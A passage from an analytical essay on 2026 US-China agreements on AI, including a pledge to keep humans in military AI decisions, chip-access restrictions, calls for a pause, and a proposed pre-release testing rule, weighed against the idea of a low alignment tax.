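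After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remark fits the claim that cheap AI safety makes agreements easier to reach, since he defended an agreement by saying it wouldn't affect the race.

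The measure may be a greater burden than he implied. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says the Chinese military wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits say which decisions belong to people. A promise to involve a human is easy to keep in peacetime, but keeping it in wartime could lose a battle, and the temptation to break it would be greatest then.

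VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the promise. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The governments also haven't said what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do. A vague promise is easy to accept because each side can decide later what it means, so this one is poor evidence that restraint itself requires little sacrifice.

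### Why the American position changed

In September Trump wanted to leave AI policy alone. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China.

No published research suggests that safety became much cheaper in those two months, but the danger had become more visible. KJZZ reports that a growing number of technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace his cyber director. His party had also just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. A change in estimated harm or in domestic politics explains the new position at least as well as a change in the alignment tax.

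The September summit also produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Either government might accept a cheap AI measure to keep the trade talks friendly, whatever it thinks about AI risk. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that China was warm in Shenzhen partly to prevent further limits on its access to chips.

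Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. The two governments were agreeing on low-cost precautions while competing harder over the computing power that determines who leads.

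None of the announced measures would pause AI development. Some American politicians want a pause, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a warning about loss of control from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Ansari and Trump disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a country would lose by stopping development, and cheaper alignment methods would not settle that disagreement.

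A rule about testing would be closer to a safety-standard agreement. Gilad Abiri proposes one in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin. He thinks the US-China AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments had scheduled another round for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Such a rule would require more of both countries than a hotline does. The governments could accept it without much trust in each other if the required tests took a few days, because developers would lose about as much as they do from 1% more training. With three months of tests, each government would want to know that the other's developers were waiting too.
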